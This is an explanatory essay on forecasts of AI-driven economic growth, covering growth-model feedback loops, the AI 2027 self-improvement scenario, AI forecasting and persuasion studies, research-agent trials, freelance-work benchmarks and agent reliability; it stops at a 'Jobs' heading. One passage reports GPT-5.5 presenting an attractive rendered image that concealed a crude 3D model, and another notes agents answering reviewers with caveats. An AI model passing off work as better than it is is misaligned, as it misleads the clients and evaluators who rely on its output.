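Some readers think even the faster projection is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, puts the paper's fastest scenario at 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen much sooner. Past rates of automation can't settle this disagreement because each kind of machine could do only a few things. A system that could learn most jobs might spread much faster.

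Bottlenecks are less reassuring about the dangers of AI. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks forward, because a chain breaks if any one link fails. In his example, an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could add little to total output, but a criminal could use it to break into the financial system or a virology lab.

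### When growth feeds on itself

The case for explosive growth rests on AI producing the things that make growth possible, including new ideas. A common way to model the production of ideas is

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × S^m

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and S is research effort. The exponent m is a measure of how much extra effort speeds up discovery, and b of how quickly new ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

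growth rate = S^m / A^b

If research effort stays constant, growth slows as the level of technology, A, rises. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate of about 0.32 for m/b in the US economy. At that value, research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year.

Now suppose that AI does the research, and that better technology brings proportionately more research effort. S then grows in step with A, and putting A in place of S gives

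growth rate = A^(m−b)

The growth rate rises over time if m is greater than b, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if m is smaller. If m is 1 and b is 0.5, every doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 41%, so each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took ten years, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 34 years. That is impossible, so the model must stop applying before then.

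With m at 0.32 times b, this loop would fade out. But AI that could do any job would add another loop, because companies could build more workers just as they build more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the two loops together could be strong enough not to fade out.

Suppose output rises by 1% and society keeps spending the same shares of it on research and investment. Research effort then rises by 1%, which eventually raises technology, and with it output, by 0.32%. The stock of machines and AI workers also rises by 1%. Doubling all the machines and workers in an economy should double its output, so this adds another 1%. The original 1% increase has led to a further increase of 1.32%, which leads to a still larger one, so growth accelerates.

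In today's economy, investment adds machines and buildings but not people. Capital earns roughly a third of income, so 1% more of it adds only about 0.33% to output. The two effects together come to 0.65%, and because this is less than 1%, each round of growth is smaller than the last. If investment could also add AI workers, the total would exceed 1% as long as 1% more machines and AI workers raised output by more than 0.68%. Growth could therefore accelerate even if doubling the machines and AI workers fell well short of doubling output.

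Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that a loop like this has operated before. For most of history, new ideas raised output, the extra output fed more people, and the larger population had more ideas. World growth took more than six thousand years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only about five hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the loop. Income per person there has since grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year. AI workers could restore the loop, because a richer society could build more of them.

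This is a good explanation of why growth stopped accelerating, though the figures for early centuries are rough. A forecast based only on the past 150 years gives 2% growth indefinitely, while extending the trend of the past 10,000 years gives infinite output by 2047. Davidson gives some weight to both trends but thinks the recent one, which rests on better data, is the better guide to the near future.

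Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could become explosive without new ideas if AI workers were cheap to copy. They calculate that hardware to match one estimate of the human brain's computation would cost about $15,000. If AI software were as efficient as a brain, and society invested at least 20% of its output, as many Western countries have, the economy would grow by more than 30% a year. But if an AI worker cost $60,000, society would have to invest more than half of its output to grow that fast.

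*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's review of many growth models, finds that automating production matters more than automating research. The 2025 revision concludes that machines able to build more of themselves would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. Machines that did only the research would speed up the change but might not cause it on their own. In these models, wages can rise or fall because workers get a rapidly shrinking share of rapidly growing output.

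*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model in which research appears more important. The model includes several fields of research that help each other, so better software might help engineers design better chips, which then speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output grows toward infinity within six years.

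Jones and Tonetti include feedback too, yet their fastest projection takes about forty years to reach the same point. The models differ in many ways, but the most important difference is probably how fast they assume automation will proceed. Jones and Tonetti base this speed on historical data, even in their faster case. Davidson and colleagues base it on recent trends in AI, and find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion as long as automation is fast enough.

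Small differences in the strength of feedback can also have large consequences. Jones and Tonetti combine all their feedback effects into one number, and growth explodes if it is greater than 1. The number is 0.95 if AI follows the historical pattern and 2.06 if every machine improves like computers. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually approach 19% a year, but too slowly for anyone alive today to see it. The historical data are too uncertain to show reliably which side of 1 the economy is on.

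Newer research has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) sets out a condition under which acceleration would sustain itself, but leaves for future work an estimate of that condition that includes economic feedback.

### Odds and objections

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They report that Davidson gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. The gap between the two estimates is wider than it looks, because theirs already allows for the possibility that such AI never arrives. All three researchers treat these judgments as tentative. Davidson also considers it quite plausible that growth will slow, since ideas are getting harder to find and the number of researchers may soon grow more slowly.

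Critics often point out that several of these models end in infinite output, which is physically impossible. Trammell and Korinek agree, but they think an economy could follow such a path for a while before it ran short of something like land or energy. It is unclear how soon that would happen. At 30% a year, output would grow 190-fold in twenty years, and energy use would have to grow nearly as much unless people found ways to use far less energy for each unit of output. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that critics who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow, but anyone who simply assumes that the limits are far away has skipped that calculation too.

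Regulation could also prevent explosive growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such regulation would last, because AI would be extremely profitable, training it keeps getting cheaper, and governments would have to cooperate worldwide for a long time. This argument is reasonable for a ban on AI but less convincing for the ordinary rules that slow down new medicines or require a licensed professional. Nearly every country already has such rules, and adopting them didn't require international coordination.

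Weak demand for what AI makes may also limit growth. If people insist on human teachers, nurses or musicians, those jobs will remain bottlenecks however capable AI becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu think people who raise this objection often fail to imagine AI that could do everything a human worker does. But customers may want a human for reasons unrelated to skill, as most people do when they watch sport.

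Such a bottleneck could still allow a period of explosive growth. In the ten-task example, if people insisted on human workers for one task and AI made the other nine free, output could rise tenfold, or a hundredfold if everyone moved to the remaining task. If output grew 30% a year, a tenfold rise would take just under nine years and a hundredfold rise about eighteen.

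## Whether AI can far exceed people and speed up its own development

Models that predict explosive growth depend on AI doing research at least as well as people do. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will far exceed people at most of the tasks that matter. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In 2025 the group expected the loop to begin within two to ten years, and thought the resulting models would make any list of AI's limitations irrelevant.

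### Whether people are already near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has left people far behind at chess, but they think few real tasks are like chess. In many tasks, chance decides so much of the outcome that even a perfect reasoner would often be wrong. They call this "irreducible error" and think trained people are already close to the limit it sets. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gives the example of the weather a year from now, which no intelligence could predict with precision, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

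He also argues that people's abilities depend more on their tools and learning than on their biology. Someone from the ancient world would find us superintelligent, although our brains are no better than theirs. AI is one of our tools, so better AI also makes people more capable, and he thinks people who use AI can stay ahead of AI acting alone. That requires people to keep adding something to the AI's work, and they may not be able to in every task.

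The AI Futures Project agrees that limits exist but sees no reason to place them at the level of the best humans. It compares placing them there to seeing that the fastest sprinter runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that the speed of light must be about the same. In forecasting, one of its examples, an observer in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were as good as anyone could get. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", people whose predictions were consistently better, and later researchers found ways to combine many people's forecasts into a more accurate one.

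In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that can help settle whether AI can far exceed people. The first was that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. The second was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

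### Forecasting against trained people

The closest test of the first prediction comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that ran a tournament for 173 AI forecasting bots in early 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus compared their combined forecasts with those of ten leading bots. The bots scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero would mean equal accuracy, so the professionals won by a small margin that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. The test matches the prediction in using a team of trained people, but its questions ranged from elections to Tesla deliveries.

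ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters, is a weaker test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had expected this to take until November. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that those forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. Although the company has a commercial interest, its objection matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor particularly emphasized teams in their prediction.

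ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current market price for some questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August reliably beat that price. The two that came closest were an AI system from the company Cassi and the median superforecaster. We would expect this result if irreducible error stopped everyone at about the same accuracy, but also if good systems mostly copied the price. GPT-4.5 appears to have done so, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

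AI has beaten some human forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in a Metaculus competition that ended in September 2026. One developer built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the competition had a horizon of only four months.

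Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains why one forecaster, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, stopped doubting AI forecasting systems. People often rely on judgment because they lack time for a full analysis, but an AI can do in half an hour what would take the forecaster a week. Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

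The first prediction has held so far, because AI has matched good teams without clearly beating them. But AI would also match them for a while if it were going to overtake them. A fairer test would use many geopolitical questions and let a professional team update its answers. Even a clear win for AI on that test would not show that it can beat people at every kind of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions long-term forecasts and conditional questions, such as how a new policy would affect crime. About a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions.

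### Persuasion against trained people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of human and AI persuaders. In four experiments with 6,923 people, participants held text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. In the first two experiments, the persuader argued for a position on a British policy issue, and participants rated their agreement before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and who chose the issues and researched them in advance. All the human persuaders could win bonuses for doing well.

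| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in percentage points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but it did not close the gap. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write short messages at human speed. In the first experiment, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once.

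This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the best people did as well as AI when both wrote at the same speed. Outside an experiment, though, a campaign doesn't have to slow the AI down, so it gets the full advantage and can hold as many conversations at once as it can pay for.

These experiments measured opinions, while the prediction was about actions that harm the person who takes them. Another experiment came closer by asking people for real donations to Save the Children, and AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers. Donating costs money, but many people are glad to do it, so this is still quite unlike persuading somebody to hand their savings to a fraudster.

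These results weaken the reason behind the prediction about self-interest, because AI clearly beat trained people at a task where Narayanan and Kapoor thought human performance was close to the limit. They do not refute the prediction itself. A direct test would have to compare AI with skilled fraudsters at persuading people to act against their own interests, which would be hard to do ethically.

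### What the mathematics of 2026 shows about creativity

In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan named creativity as one of many barriers to humanlike AI. He thinks that people improve their mental picture of a problem as they work on it, which is why sleeping on it can help, and that current models cannot do this. He said current models seemed nowhere close to connecting two distant fields the way scientists sometimes do, with a few exceptions in narrow areas such as the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He presented these ideas as hypotheses that need testing.

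One of those exceptions came in May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The results in November were harder to dismiss as narrow. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s and an algebraic relative of the famous P ≠ NP problem. The proofs show that the work needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was also proved with AI that month.

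The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of these problems that year.

People had looked for these proofs for decades, so AI must have supplied ideas or combinations of ideas that they had missed. That is strong evidence of creativity, and Narayanan's exception for narrow areas now seems much too small. But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check proofs, which lets a model try many approaches and discard the ones that fail. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. People had also already decided that these questions were worth answering. The results are much weaker evidence of how well AI can choose a question or judge a finding that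 nobody can check automatically.

### How *AI 2027* expects AI to improve itself

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its best model to write code for AI research. This helps the company build a better model sooner, which speeds up the research even more. AI takes over the coding in early 2027 and then the rest of the research, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of the year. Much as in the models of explosive growth, the process keeps accelerating only if each round makes the next one easy enough.

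Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's role in AI research will grow gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project replies that its model has no such moment either, and that progress can be gradual at each small step but still dangerously fast overall.

The AI Futures Project now expects the loop to start later than in the scenario. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. It estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and that at 75% of that pace the Automated Coder would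 arrive in mid-2027. The group also admits that some of the scenario's predictions were wrong. For example, the scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened.

These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't slow them down. The authors' model gives a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030, but one author thinks this is overconfident and puts the chance at 60%.

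### How much AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project's favourite forecasting method starts with how much AI speeds up coding by engineers at AI companies. If they work twice as fast, the speed-up is 2 and the gain is 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that the speed-up is 2 today, that the gain doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

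The starting point is uncertain. METR, a group that evaluates AI, measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though it thinks these figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to join the study. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, and they may well overestimate it. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the possible starting points give these results:

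| Speed-up today | Source | Months until it reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR, low figure | 44 |
| 1.2 | METR, high figure | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff | 13 |

Even the lowest figure would delay the result by only about two years, because the model assumes steady exponential growth. If the gain doubled every ten months instead of every five, Kokotajlo's 21 months would become 42. The evidence for rapid doubling comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's employees. Two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, gave similar dates. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the numbers for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

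Coding is also only part of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, points out that research, like the wider economy, has bottlenecks that limit how much it helps to speed up the other parts, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI made 90% of the work a hundred times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go only about nine times as fast.

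Computing power is one likely limit. Researchers have to run experiments, and if they spend half their time waiting for chips to finish running them, thinking infinitely fast would only double their pace. Neither group gives a measured estimate of this limit. The AI Futures Project recently changed its model to include the training run needed to turn better software into a better AI system, which somewhat slowed the predicted acceleration. To allow for unknown delays, one of its forecasters also required, in a quarter of the simulations, at least six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything.

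AI could get more out of the same chips by choosing better experiments, a skill the forecasters call "research taste". They cite preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 model matched human experts at this skill. But those results come from tasks with checkable answers, so they may not carry over to open-ended research.

### Four achievements that may come separately

Narayanan thinks that even successful self-improvement would do less than people expect. He separates four achievements that people often assume will arrive together:

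- AI that improves itself
- AI with humanlike abilities, including creativity
- AI capable enough to transform the economy
- superintelligence

In his view, none of these implies any of the others. "Self-improvement" could mean a system that tries many small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, a process researchers have been able to automate for years. It could also mean replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. Narayanan expects the near-term version to improve easily measured qualities, such as speed and efficiency, the most.

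He thinks AI is already capable enough to transform the economy, but that businesses will take decades to make full use of it. Superintelligence in areas such as medicine would need evidence from outside the laboratory, and more reasoning could not supply all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay made a similar point about social policy, arguing that societies will not and should not let AI run experiments on people as fast as it could.

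Narayanan is right that these achievements are logically separate, but the AI Futures Project makes the causal claim that AI which is good at AI research would find ways to remove the other limits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the two decades it took to develop self-driving cars as evidence that learning from the real world has a speed limit. The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so much of the delay came from how inefficiently AI learned from its experience. Better AI research could make that learning more efficient. It could not shorten a long drug trial, though it might produce better drugs to test.

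### What happens when agents do the research

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, expects AI systems to design their own successors without human help by December 2028. He says that when he returned from leave in early 2026, some colleagues had stopped writing code and instead managed AI agents and checked their work. Narayanan also predicts that people will move from building systems to evaluating them. But he thinks evaluation will be very hard to automate, while Clark says people often slow the agents down.

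Early attempts to automate whole research projects mostly failed. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine-learning paper. Three failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required AI systems to be first authors.

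The most careful test so far is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, including Narayanan. It used the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had already spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

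The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. Some of the agents' initial ideas closely resembled those in the original papers, but the agents abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

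Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own coding software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the problem was probably not specific to one model or its software. But two projects are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their known views could also have influenced the study. They recruited colleagues who disagreed with them, and the team never agreed on whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their first conclusions.

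These failures are the best evidence that AI could not yet run the whole loop described in *AI 2027*, but they are weaker evidence that it will not be able to soon. The two NeurIPS questions required agents to decide what would count as a good answer, whereas much of the work of improving AI can be measured with a score. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have already beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. Faster training lets a company run more experiments on the same chips, so gains on measurable tasks can speed up research even if people still choose its direction.

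Kapoor and Narayanan expect such gains to make AI more efficient without leading to explosive progress. They plan to repeat the test regularly, starting with a larger set of papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

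## Measured effects, from test scores to national output

AI's test scores have risen very fast, and AI can now complete a large share of some kinds of paid projects, but national output has barely changed. People who expect a slow transformation and people who expect a fast one both cite this record. The quickest and most precise measurements are of the models themselves, but what models can do is only the first step toward wider effects. Figures for jobs and output are closer to what people care about, but they arrive late and are also affected by interest rates, trade and the after-effects of the pandemic.

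### Test scores

Models soon get nearly everything right on an old test, so no single test can track progress for long. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit the known results to a formula of this kind:

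expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests.

According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, the scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the new record was above that trend.

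These points do not measure economic value. A rise of 14 could be worth a great deal or very little, depending on which jobs the improved abilities allow AI to do. Using one scale also assumes that benchmarks have the same order of difficulty for every test-taker, but some are trivial for people and hard for AI. The four-axis version therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The index is more useful for judging whether progress is speeding up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, proposes using it to detect the acceleration that might follow if AI took over AI research.

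### Paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on the kind of work that clients pay freelancers to do. Its 240 projects, most of them samples of past work bought from freelancers, include animating an advertisement, drawing a floor plan and analysing data. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

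An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Trained evaluators then compare it with what the professional delivered and give it one of three ratings:

1. A reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It meets the brief as well as the professional's work did, and a client would accept it.
3. A client would accept it, and it is better overall than the professional's work.

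The automation rate is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3, so an animation that is nearly good enough counts as a failure. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. But the best agent at the time passed only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% at random would have agreed about 95% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators agree on borderline work, which has probably become much more common since.

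The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for Fable 5. In November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The next best model in Anthropic's table, its own Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%, so much of the latest rise comes from one model.

Better working conditions also contributed to the increase since 2025, so it is not all due to better models. By July the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. These conditions are fair, since a business would also set up its agents well.

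AI cannot yet grade the projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human ratings of older models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the 3D model supposedly shown in the picture was crude and misshapen.

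A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work, because the projects cover only 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with people or waiting to see results. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* adds that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. In the index's July results, AI's success rate did not fall as projects took people longer, and AI still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

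In July, the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If Fable 5.2 spent that much every time and succeeded 41.3% of the time, each acceptable result would cost about $363, and someone would still have to check which results were acceptable. That cost is well below the average price of a human freelancer's project but above the median. Actual spending is probably lower, because the centre chose a limit that most projects would not reach. The price of Anthropic's best public model also fell by 20% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

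So far, there is little sign that clients have stopped hiring freelancers for AI-related work. Upwork (2026) reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total earnings rose by about 65%. Where experts used AI within an established profession, volume rose by 72% and earnings by 22%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, also found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. Both companies benefit from this message. Some of the growth may also have come at the expense of freelancers who do not use AI, which figures on AI-related work alone cannot show.

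### Reliability

An agent that completes a project once may fail at the same project the next day. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this separately from accuracy. The team, which includes Narayanan, borrowed four ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, and turned them into twelve measures:

- consistency: whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time
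- robustness: whether it copes with software faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions
- predictability: whether its confidence matches its results
- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how badly

The team tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to May 2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline. Each agent did every task five times. The team also made tools fail at random and reworded the instructions to include the typos and abbreviations that real customers use.

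The study scores the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds gets 1, one that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36. An agent that always fails also gets 1, because its outcome is just as predictable. The first version of the study, in February, scored every task with mixed results as 0, an error the researchers have since corrected.

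Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the corrected results. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on each measure, so the agents with those scores may differ from row to row.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

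Overall reliability is the average of the three measures above it in the table. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Accuracy varies much more than reliability does, but the two scales are hard to compare. Robustness was already so high in most of the older models that it had little room to rise. Predictability improved a lot, though accuracy accounts for part of that. An agent that is always fully confident gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it would seem more predictable just by getting more answers right. Consistency is the strongest evidence for the researchers' claim. The newest models were somewhat more reliable at customer service, but on the general research tasks GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

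In *New Paper*, a post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list ways they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, though they made it before running the tests. High enough accuracy might make reliability irrelevant, but they think an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to be right 99.9 to 99.999% of the time. They also point out that agents would become perfectly reliable in about three years on a straight-line projection, but they don't believe this, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

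IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out after these tests, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. That would require about 91% accuracy on each attempt if every question were equally hard, but only 62.5% if the model always got the same questions right and the same ones wrong. The figure alone does not show which pattern the model follows.

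Rabanser and colleagues suggest that unreliability is one reason AI has not affected employment more quickly. This is plausible for agents that work alone, but it explains less about coding assistants and other tools whose output a person checks. Most experiments with workers have tested tools of this second kind.

### Experiments with workers

In early studies, AI usually made workers much more productive. Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let a random half use ChatGPT (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at three companies with nearly 5,000 programmers, and estimated that a coding assistant raised the number of tasks they completed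 by 26%. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support staff as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant. Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, and beginners gained the most.

The best-known exception comes from METR, which evaluates AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues asked 16 programmers to list tasks that needed doing in large software projects they knew well. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

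Sixteen people are a small sample, and they were unusually hard to help because they knew their code so well. Their mistake about whether AI had made them faster or slower matters more, because it is a reason to put less trust in surveys that ask workers how much time they save.

METR tried again with more programmers and newer tools, starting in the second half of 2025. In its February 2026 report, programmers who had taken part before needed about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, which correspond to the speed-ups of roughly 1.2 and 1.04 given earlier. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. Both estimates are probably too low, because some programmers refused to join and others held back the tasks on which they thought AI would help most. As AI gets more useful, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without it.

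Even a perfect trial measures only how individuals do one kind of task. A programmer who finishes 26% more tasks may have to wait for colleagues to review them, and a writer who finishes early may stop work for the day. Trials can show that AI could raise a firm's output, but researchers need data from the firm itself to find out whether it has.

### What firms report

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. The figures don't measure how much firms depend on AI, so a shop that writes an occasional advertisement with ChatGPT counts as much as a company that has rebuilt itself around agents.

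In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of respondents said AI had affected their company's operating profit at all, the same share as before. Most of the nearly 6,000 executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) reported little measurable impact, according to Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who advises Upwork. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is nearly half a percentage point a year, well above Acemoglu's forecast but far below explosive growth.

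AI can make companies more productive without raising their profits. If every accounting firm uses AI to prepare tax returns in half the time, competition will push down the price of a tax return, and customers will get most of the benefit. Executives may also be as mistaken about AI's effects as METR's programmers were. But if AI were already replacing a large part of these companies' staff, executives would surely have noticed the change in their wage bills.

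### Jobs

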